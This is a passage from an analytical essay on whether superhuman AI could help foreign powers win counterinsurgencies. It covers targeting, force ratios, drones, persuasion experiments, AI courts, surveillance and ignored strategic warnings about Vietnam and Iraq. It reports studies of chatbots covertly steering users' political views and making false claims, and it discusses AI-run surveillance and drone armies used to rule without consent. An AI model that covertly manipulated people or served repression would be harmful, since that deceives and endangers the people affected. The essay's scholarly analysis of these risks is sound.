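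The labels are another problem, because a classifier learns from examples that people have already marked as insurgents or civilians. In Kandahar, some of those examples would have come from Gul Agha Sherzai, who called his rivals Taliban. A program trained on his accusations could have become very good at finding his rivals, and it would have looked accurate when tested against more of his accusations. Superhuman AI would catch some of these lies by comparing them with phone records or old land disputes. It would have less to compare them with in a village where few people used phones and the only witnesses worked for the governor.

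Lindsay (2023) argues more broadly in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* that AI has succeeded in business because companies have plenty of data, stable rules and clear goals. In war, events are rare and differ from one case to the next, the enemy keeps changing its behaviour, and people on the same side disagree about what they want. As AI makes prediction easier, good data and human judgement about what is worth doing become more valuable. Lindsay therefore expects enemies to attack both, by planting false data and by moving the fighting to places and kinds of target that the AI was not trained on.

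Lindsay was writing about machine learning as it stood in 2023, and he called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, "still just science fiction". Some of the obstacles he described are limits of that technology. For example, he doubted that AI could handle long chains of reasoning that need common sense, which superhuman AI could do by definition. Other obstacles would remain. Even superhuman AI could not recover a conversation that no one recorded, and an enemy who knows that machines are watching will stage things to mislead them. But superhuman AI could gather new data by sending a drone to look or telling a patrol what to ask, which would make it harder to fool than the systems Lindsay had in mind.

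### Controlling the enemy's losses

In Vietnam, the communists could reduce their losses whenever they liked by avoiding battle. That worked because American troops lost track of them once they withdrew into the forest. If small drones could follow a guerrilla unit from an ambush back to where its men slept, withdrawing would no longer protect them.

The drone campaign in Pakistan gives some idea of what would happen next. Militants there could still limit their losses, but mainly by cutting back their activities. It is hard to justify killing a guerrilla who buries his rifle and goes back to farming, but he isn't hurting anyone in the meantime.

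An intervener might accept this as a victory, but it would last only as long as the surveillance, since the farmer can dig up his rifle after the machines leave. Holding the country would therefore carry an annual cost, and in the earlier endurance example any such cost eventually used up a fixed tolerance. Superhuman AI could keep the enemy from controlling the pace of the fighting, but the enemy could still wait for the intervener to leave.

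### How many soldiers machines could replace

Soldiers in an irregular war spend much of their time guarding people and roads, so the number an army needs depends more on the size of the population than on the number of guerrillas. In *Force Requirements in Stability Operations*, Quinlivan (1995) compared several past operations by their combined number of police and soldiers.

| Operation | Security forces | Population | Security forces per 1,000 people |
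|---|---|---|---|
| Punjab, India, early 1990s | 115,000 | 20.2 million | About 6 |
| Dominican Republic, 1965 | 24,000 | 3.6 million | About 7 |
| Malaya, 1952 | 111,000 | 5.5 million | About 20 |
| Northern Ireland | 32,000 | 1.6 million | About 20 |

Planners later turned the highest figures into a rule that success takes 20 security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants. Quinlivan had proposed no such rule and called the cases "suggestive rather than definitive". According to Woodford's *Manpower and Counterinsurgency* (2016), the US Army's 2006 counterinsurgency manual still endorsed the idea, but the 2014 edition dropped it.

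For a country of 30 million people, the rule gives 600,000 security personnel, six times the peak American force in Afghanistan. Local police and soldiers count towards the total, but foreign troops need time at home between tours. By Quinlivan's figures, an army that keeps a third of its soldiers abroad on six-month tours gives each of them only 12 months at home before the next tour. If the intervener supplied half of the 600,000, it would need an army of 900,000 to keep up that schedule, or 1.5 million to give soldiers 24 months at home.

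Machines could take over much of the work of watching roads, guarding bridges and moving supplies. They need repairs, but unlike soldiers, they do not need a year at home between deployments. AI could also make the remaining soldiers more effective. Few American advisers in Vietnam spoke Vietnamese, but a good AI interpreter would let any soldier talk to a village elder.

An army of machines might have the same problem as the mechanised units in Iraq that had too little contact with civilians to learn who the insurgents were. People might be reluctant to confide in a robot. But informers mainly need to know that someone will protect them at night, and a machine that stayed in the village would protect them better than a patrol that returned to base at dusk. No army has tried this, so we can only guess how these effects would balance.

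A larger force may also help less than the rule implies. Woodford reviewed several statistical studies, which all linked more manpower with more success but differed on the size of the effect. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman estimated that going from 5 to 80 troops per 1,000 people in the area of operations raised the chance of success by less than 15 per cent. In a war zone with 30 million people, that would mean going from 150,000 troops to 2.4 million. Analysts at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, found a stronger effect after rescoring the outcomes of several wars. They put the chance of success at 50 to 60 per cent with 20 to 25 troops per 1,000 people, and at more than 75 per cent with over 40.

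Governments may send their largest forces to the hardest wars, which would make troops look less useful than they are. The studies also cover only human forces. A state with superhuman AI and automated factories might one day put several machines in every street, which is far outside past experience. Still, there is little evidence that the losing armies lacked only numbers.

### Fewer casualties and more wars

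If machines did most of the dangerous work, far fewer of the intervener's soldiers would die. A democracy might then be willing to stay in a foreign country indefinitely, or to start more wars.

The war in Afghanistan suggests that low casualties make a long stay possible but do not guarantee it. Few Americans were still dying there when Trump and Biden decided to leave, but the war had no end in sight and neither president thought its purpose justified staying. Replacing soldiers with machines would have saved most of the American lives still being lost, but it would not have given either president a better reason to stay.

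Researchers have mainly studied how people react to the start of an operation. In survey experiments for *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, Walsh and Schulzke tested whether using drones makes Americans more willing to support an attack. Earlier research had found that it does, but in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, McDonald and Walsh (2020) argued that this research might have exaggerated the effect. People who hear that a government has chosen drones may guess that the mission would be very dangerous for soldiers, and may be reacting to that danger as well as to the weapon. In three new experiments, McDonald and Walsh led people to believe that the weather had determined the choice. Support was then about the same for drones and ground troops.

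These experiments give good reason to doubt that drones make the public eager for war. But participants judged a single hypothetical attack, whereas opposition to the wars in Korea and Vietnam grew as casualties accumulated over years. A weapon that makes no difference to public support at the start of a war could still make a large difference years later.

Public opinion does not look like a firm barrier to robot armies either. In all nine countries surveyed in *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), people gave the least support to AI that kills without human oversight, but average support for it was below the midpoint of the scale only in the United Kingdom.

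Leaders' own calculations may push them towards more wars. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation submitted in 2023, modelled major powers confronting each other over a third country. It concluded that autonomous weapons could make war more likely by making it easier to win, cheaper or more politically rewarding. But in the accompanying survey, robotic weapons had no significant effect on Russians' support for an intervention.

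A government could then succeed in a larger share of its interventions and still fail more times, because it intervenes more often. Suppose it could intervene in ten foreign wars. With human soldiers, it intervenes in two and has a 50 per cent chance of success in each, so on average it fails once. With machines, its chance of success rises to 60 per cent, but it intervenes in six of the ten, so on average it fails 2.4 times. This is an example of Caverley's moral hazard, and the government could avoid it by being as selective with machines as it was with soldiers.

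Lindsay also argues that a state shows it cares about the outcome of a war when it sends soldiers to die, but not when it sends robots. An enemy facing robots may conclude that the state will give up if the war becomes painful, and look for ways to cause pain that the robots cannot prevent. Lindsay expects enemies to attack civilians, spread the war to other regions or drag it out. Iran did something like this in 2026 when it choked off shipping through the Strait of Hormuz.

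### The weaker side's AI

The weaker side would also have machines, and criminal gangs have shown how quickly cheap ones can spread. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, with another 260 in six months of 2023, according to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026). People linked to the cartels have reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly attack drones, though the attacks had been increasing for years before this was reported.

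Kempkey and colleagues point out that so far human skill has spread, not knowledge of AI. They expect this to change if capable open-weight models become available. The developers of these models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable computers can run them. An insurgent group could use one to plan attacks, translate captured documents or learn to evade a new sensor. The group would still need explosives, vehicles and people willing to take risks. For this reason, Kempkey and colleagues are more confident that AI will increase the number and success of attacks than that it will make them more severe.

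Cheap weapons could also make attrition more about money than lives. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that AI helps systems costing thousands of dollars destroy systems costing millions, and that the side using the cheaper systems does not need technology as advanced as its opponent's. Suppose a guerrilla drone costs $2,000 and one in ten destroys a $2 million patrol robot. The guerrillas spend $20,000 for each robot they destroy, so the intervener loses $100 for every dollar the guerrillas spend. Voters might tolerate this for much longer than they would tolerate dead soldiers, but the intervener would still have to pay for the robots.

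The intervener could build cheap robots too, and superhuman AI would presumably be very good at designing them. At $20,000 a robot, the two sides' losses in this example would be equal, and the intervener is far richer. An exchange ratio like the one in *The LLM Mirage* is therefore a bigger problem for armies that keep buying expensive equipment than for strong states in general.

Insurgents could also disperse further, into groups of two or three who rarely meet, but such a scattered movement could not easily do what the Taliban did in collecting taxes and running courts. Sanctuary may be their best protection because it can depend more on politics than on concealment, as it did for the Taliban's leaders around Quetta in Pakistan.

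### Overwhelming dominance or adaptation

All of these responses assume that the weaker side can keep up well enough to respond. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think it might not. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and suggest that a nation that alone had it might be as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs, because it would speed up all military research and give its owner one new weapon after another. They also expect a country's power to depend on how many AI chips it has, and a state could run vastly more copies of its AI than any insurgent group.

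Hendrycks and colleagues present this as a danger, and they expect rival states to sabotage any project that came close to it. They distinguish two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries but would still have to fear nuclear retaliation. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also defeat their nuclear forces, which would leave other countries at its mercy.

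The comparison with the Aztecs is imperfect. Lindsay calls such lopsided contests "exceptional outliers" in military history. Cortés also had many thousands of local allies, above all the Tlaxcalans, who wanted to be rid of Aztec rule, and a smallpox epidemic killed a large part of the population during the war. Spain wanted to own the country and stayed for three centuries, whereas the United States wanted to leave Afghanistan with a friendly government in place.

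*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that superintelligence would be militarily decisive only if the leap in capability was too fast for rivals to keep up and also undermined their nuclear weapons. These conditions matter most between great powers. An insurgent group has no nuclear weapons and cannot run a rival AI project, so a strong state could gain a huge lead over it even if progress was gradual. But insurgents often have a great power as a patron, as North Vietnam had the Soviet Union and China. If the patron kept up with the strong state's AI, it could give the insurgents some of its own.

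By contrast, Weisiger (2025) argues in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* that adaptation would limit "even a perfect intelligence". A force can make itself unpredictable. If guerrillas choose at random which of ten villages to attack, and the army can guard only one, it has a one-in-ten chance of guarding the right one, however intelligent its AI is. Armies also develop countermeasures, as both sides in Ukraine have done with jamming and nets against drones. Machines at the front need constant replacement, so the speed of production limits the speed of the war.

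If the guerrillas draw lots to choose a village, the state can't predict their target, but it can still watch them. A drone that saw them set out could warn the right village, and a state with enough machines could guard all ten villages. *Synthetic Counteradaptation* (2026) makes the related point that a side that could predict its opponent perfectly would choose a first move that left no room for a reply, but that the opponent can adapt again as soon as the side's knowledge of it is incomplete. So the disagreement is partly about how intelligent the machines are and partly about how much of a country they could observe.

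Much of Weisiger's military argument also concerns wars between advanced armies, which have the firepower to destroy almost anything they can see. Insurgents seldom have that firepower, and Weisiger accepts that the gap between armies that use AI well and those that do not would grow. His military argument is therefore weaker for irregular wars than for a war between the United States and China.

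His political argument applies directly to irregular wars. He says a lack of military capacity was not why the United States failed to impose its preferred form of government on Afghanistan and Iraq. This is mostly right, but a shortage of troops and poor information both helped the Iraqi insurgency grow.

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the measures states would take to protect their nuclear weapons. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report this view in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* but are wary of any confident answer. They compare people speculating about the question to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a fair warning about unknown weapons, but it supports a forecast of total dominance no more than a forecast of stalemate.

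Part of the disagreement disappears once it is clear what kind of AI each work assumes.

| Work | AI it assumes | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsay | Machine learning that makes predictions but leaves judgement to people | Long, indecisive conflicts |
| Weisiger | AGI that decides better and faster than people | Real but limited advantages |
| Katzke and Futerman | AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks | Decisive only after a very fast leap that also defeats nuclear deterrence |
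| Hendrycks and colleagues | AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, held by one state | Possibly overwhelming dominance |

Superhuman AI here means AI at least as capable as Weisiger's AGI but not necessarily as far ahead of people as the superintelligence in *Superintelligence Strategy*. At the lower end of that range, it could plausibly find most insurgents and spare most of the intervener's soldiers. It could also have identified the house in Quetta where each Taliban leader was sleeping. An American president would still have had to decide whether killing them was worth a conflict with Pakistan, and only a strategic monopoly would have made that easy.

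## Whether superhuman AI could win consent or rule without it

An army that could find every insurgent would still need everyone else to obey the government it was defending, and to keep obeying after the army left. AI might persuade people to support that government, or help it govern well enough to earn their support. It might also let the government watch people closely enough to rule without their support.

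### What the persuasion experiments found

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each chat with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The model argued for a set position, and people rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after. The chats averaged nine minutes. A model told simply to be persuasive moved people by 8.3 points, while one told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point.

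Many of the chatbots' factual claims were wrong. When OpenAI's GPT-4o had to rely on facts, its accuracy fell from roughly 80 to 60 per cent, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The same article describes a study in *Nature* by Hause Lin and colleagues. Before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, their chatbots argued for the candidate each voter liked less. People came to like that candidate more, but Americans seldom changed how they planned to vote.

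In written conversation, AI already outperforms the best human persuaders that researchers have tested it against. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders who included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, but AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further than they did. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A chat with AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for a chat with a professional canvasser.

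| Subject of the chats | People | Shift straight afterwards | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy issues, Britain (2025 study) | 76,977 | 8 to 11 points | About 40% of the shift left after a month |
| Candidates, United States | Over 2,300 | 2 to 4 points | Weaker but still present after a month |
| Candidates, Canada and Poland | 3,648 | About 10 points | – |
| Policy issues, Britain (2026 study) | 2,782 who answered again | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |

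A government that relied on persuasion would have to keep persuading people, because most of the effect wears off within months. The human persuaders' effect had disappeared by the last follow-up.

The AI's lead over the debaters came mainly from speed. It answered almost instantly with about 294 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. An AI speaking aloud to a village elder could not talk much faster than a person, so it might lose much of this advantage.

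An intervener also needs people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of short AI chats on 14,779 British adults. The chats raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already sympathised with the cause.

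Signing a petition is far less dangerous than telling a patrol where a bomb is. The result may also help insurgents as much as governments, because a movement with many quiet sympathisers could use AI to turn some of them into couriers or lookouts.

### Persuasion by an occupier

The people in these experiments were volunteers paid to sit through an argument. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary life. The researchers gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot and four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some voters had a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered an opening. Others used a normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive chat at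 the end.

The single open chat moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of stealthy persuasion moved it by about one point, which could easily have been chance, though a broader measure of opinion did show a very small effect. The chatbot rarely had an opening to bring up its message, and four in ten people in the stealth group never saw it. People also rated the stealthy chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it. An occupier could force people to use its own chatbot by blocking the others, but it could not easily make them discuss politics with the chatbot.

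The participants had no particular reason to distrust the chatbot. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested the effect of giving people one. In the study, 2,144 Americans discussed a mistaken economic belief with ChatGPT, some after being told that it was biased against their party. The strongest warning reduced the change in belief by 28 per cent, and people who read it wrote more and argued back more. Distrust of the chatbot therefore weakens its persuasion but doesn't eliminate it, at least when the distrust is mild and the subject is economics.

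People under occupation usually have much stronger reasons for distrust. In the 2011 survey, Pashtun men whose families had been harmed by foreign forces viewed those forces much less favourably. Changing one's mind can also be dangerous. Unlike a British volunteer persuaded to back a new tax policy, an Afghan farmer who came to support the government in Kabul risked death if the Taliban found out, however good the argument that had persuaded him.

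Russia has already tried automated propaganda on an occupied population. DFRLab's *Digital occupation* (2025) describes 3,634 automated accounts that posted pro-Russian comments on Telegram channels in occupied parts of Ukraine between January 2024 and April 2025. They posted more than 316,000 AI-generated comments, according to *Digital occupation* in the Ukrainian outlet Euromaidan Press. Russia had prepared for this by moving residents onto Russian telephone networks and cutting off Ukrainian media. The Moscow Times' *Online, Russia Invents Ukrainians Who Cheer On Its Occupation* (2025) found fake accounts on the Russian social network VKontakte posing as Ukrainians who welcome the occupation.

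These counts don't show whether anyone changed their mind. The disguise suggests the people running the accounts expected residents to discount anything an obvious Russian said. But fake neighbours may be useful even if they persuade nobody. A resident who believes everyone around him supports the occupation will be slower to look for allies against it. That would help keep a town quiet, though it would not give residents a reason to defend the occupier's government.

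Weisiger argues that no message, however well written, could convince soldiers or citizens to act against their core interests. He also expects that people who suspected an enemy's AGI of writing propaganda would resist harder and begin to doubt genuine messages too. His first claim is too strong if it applies to every individual, since swindlers regularly talk people into ruining themselves, but it is more convincing for a whole population, whose members can warn each other. As for his second claim, the American experiment found more arguing but no overall backlash. People in an occupied country might react more strongly, but nobody has run the experiment in one.

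AI has beaten world-champion debaters and its persuasive effects still faded, so the usual reply to Weisiger, that no one has tested a superhuman persuader, is now only partly true. But researchers have not tested a system far more capable than today's, or one that has interacted with the same person for years. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, suggests in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that such a system could essentially brainwash many people, perhaps most, into any ideology. He points to the attachments people form with AI companions and to cases in which chatbots seem to have fed delusions.

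People with AI companions have mostly chosen to keep talking to them, but residents of an occupied town might not choose to keep talking to the occupier's AI. The evidence so far supports Weisiger when people know who is speaking. It is much less informative about an AI that people depend on every day for work, medical advice and company, and whose owner they no longer think about.

### Courts, audits and services

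Better government would give people a reason to support the state without persuasion. In Afghanistan, farmers turned to the Taliban's judges because the state's courts were slow and corrupt. A superhuman AI would have no relatives to favour or reason to take bribes. It could question both sides of a land dispute in their own language, check their accounts of who had farmed the field against old satellite images, and give a ruling the same day.

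Someone would still have to enforce the ruling, as the Taliban's armed men did. In a government district, the man who had taken the land was often a strongman allied with the government, so Kabul would have had to send police against him.

Simple technology has sometimes reduced corruption in weak administrations. In the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, officials used to steal a large share of welfare payments. *Building State Capacity* (2016), by Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar, reports on a randomised trial there of payment cards linked to fingerprints, covering about 19 million people. In the trial, the cards got money to people faster and cut theft from the state's public works programme by about 40 per cent. The state government wanted the cards to work and kept supporting them against officials who lost money.

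Afghanistan tried something similar in 2009, when a pilot scheme in Wardak province began paying police officers by mobile phone. Commanders had always taken a cut of their officers' pay, so some officers thought they had received a raise. One commander then collected his men's phones and tried to draw their salaries himself. The system worked as intended, but the commander still had his job and his authority over the men.

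Audits would face the same problem. AI could compare an army's payroll with fingerprints and phone records and find most of the soldiers who don't exist in a day. But in many of the worst cases, leaders already knew of the accusations and protected the accused, as Karzai did with his aide and American officials did with Abdul Raziq. Superhuman auditors would make abuses harder to deny and let willing donors cut off money faster.

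Corruption also helped hold these governments together. In Hazelton's account, governments beat insurgents partly by buying off rival elites. An AI that stopped a commander from stealing his men's pay might also remove his reason for staying on the government's side. The intervener could replace his militia with machines, but the host government would then depend on foreigners for its army as well as its budget.

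It is also unclear who would get the credit for services that AI provided. Afghanistan's National Solidarity Programme gave villages money for wells, roads and similar projects through elected councils. Andrew Beath, Fotini Christia and Ruben Enikolopov evaluated it in 500 villages, half of them chosen at random to take part first. People in that half thought better of the government while the projects were under way, but most of the improvement faded once the work was finished. Support seems to have depended on the government continuing to deliver. This is moderately encouraging for AI, because a software service could keep running long after a construction grant had been spent.

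But villagers would want to know who controlled the AI. If an American company ran the courts from abroad, a farmer who won back his field would have a reason to want the Americans to stay, but little reason to thank the government in Kabul. Giving that government control of the system would solve this problem, but it would also let officials alter the land records or ignore the rulings. The choice of law would also cause trouble, because a court that applied Islamic law as Kandahar's villagers understood it might be popular there but unacceptable to American voters, especially in cases about women.

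AI administration would probably help most where a government already wanted to govern well but lacked trained people. South Vietnam in 1970 had a land reform that many tenant farmers wanted, and AI could have mapped the fields and settled claims much faster than the country's officials did. Where leaders live off corruption, better tools would mainly give them and their foreign backers information they already have.

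### Amodei's four tools

Amodei worries more about governments that would not need anyone's support. He fears a swarm of millions or billions of armed drones that could defeat any army and then follow every citizen around. He also fears surveillance by an AI that could break into almost any computer and make sense of everything it found. It could list everyone who disagreed with the government, including people who had never said so. The government could use personalised propaganda to influence the population's loyalty, and a strategic adviser, which he calls a "virtual Bismarck" after the statesman who unified Germany, would plan how to use the drones, surveillance and propaganda.

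Amodei notes that today's autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and that people often have limits to how inhumane they will be. Intervening powers and their host governments have faced a similar problem, from the Portuguese officers who overthrew their own government to the Afghan garrisons that surrendered by agreement. AI-controlled drones would neither overthrow their government nor surrender by agreement, provided that the AI obeyed its owners, as Amodei's scenario assumes.

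Research on China suggests that earlier, weaker AI has helped police limit unrest. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman compared police purchases of facial recognition systems with reports of local unrest, and found that police bought more after protests. To test whether the technology worked, they looked at weather that makes protests more likely. Such weather increased unrest less where police had already bought more of the technology. In later work, they found that autocracies and weak democracies tended to buy Chinese facial recognition in years when they had unrest at home.

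Xu Xu's *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021) studied an older police database project as it spread across Chinese counties. After a county got the system, its government spent more on public security and arrested more activists, but provided fewer public goods. Xu argues that a government that can't identify its opponents has to keep everybody reasonably content. Once it can identify them, it can arrest those few and spend less on everyone else. If he is right, an intervener that gave its host excellent surveillance might weaken the host's motive to govern well.

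Both studies concern a strong state policing its own territory, with millions of officials who speak the language. Protest is also much easier to suppress than guerrillas who have a sanctuary. Xinjiang, in western China, is a closer case. The authorities there used AI surveillance against the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, and there has been little open resistance since. It is hard to tell how much the surveillance contributed, because the authorities also detained perhaps a million people and filled the region with police stations. China also considers Xinjiang part of its own country and has no plan to leave.

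### When the watcher leaves

Fear can change behaviour, so control by machines could achieve some aims that require only compliance. It would not create legitimacy, but it would make it practical to use constant force on everyone. People might behave the same way under a government they accepted as under one that only watched them, and an outsider might not be able to tell which it was until the surveillance stopped.

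Forty years of surveillance kept East Germans obedient, but few were willing to defend the state once the Soviet Union stopped protecting it. The secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 staff and perhaps 180,000 informers in a country of 16 million. Soviet troops also backed the government and had crushed an uprising against it in 1953, but in 1989 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, made it clear that they would not do so again. On 9 October some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the security forces held back. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

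The same events also support Amodei, because armed men in Leipzig decided not to fire, whereas machines would have fired if ordered to. An intervening power might therefore try to leave behind an automated army and surveillance system, so that the host government could survive without foreign troops or popular support.

This might work for some time, but the machines would need parts and software updates, just as the Afghan air force needed foreign contractors. If the intervener supplied them from abroad, the annual cost might be too low for voters to notice. The host would then depend on that support and could fall whenever a later president or parliament cut it. If the host could maintain everything itself, it would no longer need the intervener and might stop being friendly.

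Whoever captured the control centre of an automated army would also capture the country. The Taliban took over biometric scanners and databases in 2021, and an automated army would be far more valuable. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that Amodei worries about too few "fingers on the button". A small group that could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation could also use it to seize power. This danger would be serious in a country with a history of coups, such as South Vietnam in the 1960s.

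Whether obedience under watch counts as success depends on the political aim.

| Political aim | Would obedience under watch achieve it? |
|---|---|
| Keep Chechnya inside Russia | Yes, since Moscow intends to stay |
| Stop terrorists using Afghanistan as a base | Yes, for as long as the watching lasts |
| Make sure Gaza cannot threaten Israel | Yes, for as long as the watching lasts |
| An Iraq able to govern, sustain and defend itself | Only if Iraqis could run the system without help |
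| A South Vietnam free to guide itself in its own way | No, because the system's owner would decide who ruled |
| Free the Iraqi people | No, the method would defeat the aim |

The aims that control could achieve are mostly preventive, but they are still important. If the United States had wanted only to keep al-Qaeda out of Afghanistan, thorough machine surveillance might have done it with very few American deaths, whatever Afghans thought of their government.

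Democracies might refuse to build such a system. Amodei calls mass surveillance and propaganda illegitimate when a democracy uses them on its own people, but he would allow their use against foreign autocracies. People under occupation fit neither case. Afghans in 2010 were not American citizens, and most were not America's enemies. By Amodei's standard, an American government could argue that watching all of them was a defence against the Taliban, while telling them that it had come to help them govern themselves. To keep that promise, it would eventually have to switch the system off without knowing how many Afghans would still obey the government in Kabul afterwards.

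## Whether leaders would take better strategic advice

Better targeting, persuasion and surveillance would help a government fight a war it had already chosen. A superhuman AI might do more good before a war begins, by warning leaders that the war would probably fail or that its aim was not worth the lives and money. Human advisers gave such warnings about Vietnam and Iraq, and leaders mostly went ahead anyway.

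### The SIGMA war games

In the 1960s the Pentagon ran a series of war games called SIGMA, in which officials played the American and communist sides and a control team decided what happened. Each game took almost 1,000 hours of work to design and run, according to *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024). In April 1964, three teams of about 15 players met for four days to play SIGMA I-64, according to the archive record of the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report*. In the game, the American side bombed North Vietnam, and the North responded by sending more troops south. By the end, the Americans could either expand the war and risk Chinese intervention, or back down and lose prestige.

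Harold Ford, a CIA officer who took part in the games, described them in the agency's history of the period, *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*. He and a colleague told the CIA's director afterwards that cutting off the North's help would not ensure victory, because the Viet Cong drew most of their strength from the South. They wrote that without enough political and military potential there, the United States would only be using "its great, but irrelevant, armed strength", and Colonel Tu also used the word "irrelevant" in Hanoi 11 years later.

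More senior officials played in September 1964, including General Wheeler, the Air Force chief Curtis LeMay and McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser. That game also ended in stalemate. In the game, the player acting as president sent Marines to South Vietnam on 26 February 1965, ten days before Johnson sent them on 8 March. The game recorded in the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA II-65 Final Report* ran from 26 to 30 July 1965. While it was under way, Johnson announced that he was raising American forces in Vietnam from 75,000 to 125,000. Schneider and Ganz found much the same forecast throughout the series, from 1962 to 1967: bombing would not break Hanoi's will, and the United States would face a long and costly war.

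George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, asked his superior, Dean Rusk, why the government was considering air attacks that had been ineffective in a recent war game. He apparently got no answer. LeMay and others complained that the games gave too little weight to air power, and McNamara thought the games put human emotion above rational calculations of damage.

Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results got past McNamara to the president. Kempster (1985) reports in *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* that Robert Johnson, who led a related State Department study in 1964, thought the president probably did read that study's findings. Advisers did keep some warnings from the president. In November 1964 a panel of intelligence officers judged that bombing would probably not work, but Rusk, McNamara and William Bundy did not mention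 this when they met the president on 19 November. The final report left out the panel's dissent.

The president hardly needed the panel's warning about bombing. On 30 December he cabled Saigon that he had "never felt that this war will be won from the air", yet he began Rolling Thunder two months later. Robert Johnson's study suggests why the president went ahead, since its committee could not offer any other strategy that might prevent a communist victory. The historian Mark Moyar argued similarly at a 2024 Hoover Institution discussion that the president expected the war to be awful but thought the alternative was much worse. Showing that one option will fail doesn't help much if the leader thinks every other option is worse.

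### The CIA on the price of losing

The alternative looked so bad mainly because of the domino theory, which held that if South Vietnam became communist, its neighbours would follow. In March 1964 the National Security Council made the theory part of official policy. Ford reports that the council asked for the CIA's view only about ten weeks later. The agency's senior analysts replied that no other country in the region, except possibly Cambodia, was likely to fall quickly. But that September the CIA's director, John McCone, told the president that the rest of Southeast Asia would fall.

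On 12 September 1967, CIA director Richard Helms sent President Johnson a 33-page study of what failure in Vietnam would cost the United States. Lawrence (2011), in *The Consequences of Defeat in Vietnam*, calls it the only detailed official study of the subject between 1965 and the end of Johnson's presidency. It drew on the opinions of more than 30 CIA officials, who expected a negotiated compromise that would bring the communists to power in South Vietnam, perhaps within a year of the end of fighting. They expected Laos and Cambodia to become communist too, but America's other Asian allies and NATO to hold. The study described the risks of failure as "probably more limited and controllable than most previous argument has indicated".

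Helms delivered the study in a sealed envelope and assured Johnson that "We are not defeatist out here." McNamara discovered it only while researching his memoirs, according to Gardner in *Selected Vietnam NIEs, 1948-1975*. Johnson left no record of his reaction. Lawrence suggests that he may have thought he could still win, doubted the forecast or feared that withdrawal would hurt him in the 1968 election. A president looking for reasons to continue could also have found some in the study, which described considerable harm from withdrawal. The State Department's *316. Editorial Note* summarises this harm as permanent damage to America's international position, which is hard to reconcile with Lawrence's account.

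Most of the forecast came true after 1975, but this doesn't prove that leaving in 1967 would have been as safe. Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's prime minister at the time, argued that the American war gave his country and its neighbours time to grow stronger. The United States had also improved relations with China by 1975. Still, the CIA had given Johnson a serious argument that the damage from losing would be tolerable, and more than 25,000 Americans died in the war after he received it.

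### Warnings about Iraq

In January 2003 the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates joint assessments by American intelligence agencies, circulated two papers on what might follow an invasion of Iraq. The analysts expected building a democracy to be long, difficult and probably turbulent. They saw a significant chance that Iraqi groups would fight each other unless an occupying force stopped them, and they thought al-Qaeda would try to exploit the situation. The Senate Intelligence Committee published both papers in 2007.

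The next month Conrad Crane and Andrew Terrill of the US Army War College warned in *Reconstructing Iraq* that the United States could win the war and lose the peace. They listed 135 tasks for an occupation and advised against breaking up the Iraqi army. Bremer disbanded it three months later. The State Department had spent much of the previous year working with Iraqi exiles on a project to plan for the occupation. Rumsfeld told Jay Garner, the retired general in charge of postwar planning, to remove the project's director from his team.

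These warnings reached the government, but senior officials expected most Iraqis to welcome the invasion and wanted to leave quickly. Preparing for a long occupation would also have made the war look more expensive before Congress and the public had accepted it. That may be why Wolfowitz rejected General Shinseki's troop estimate so quickly.

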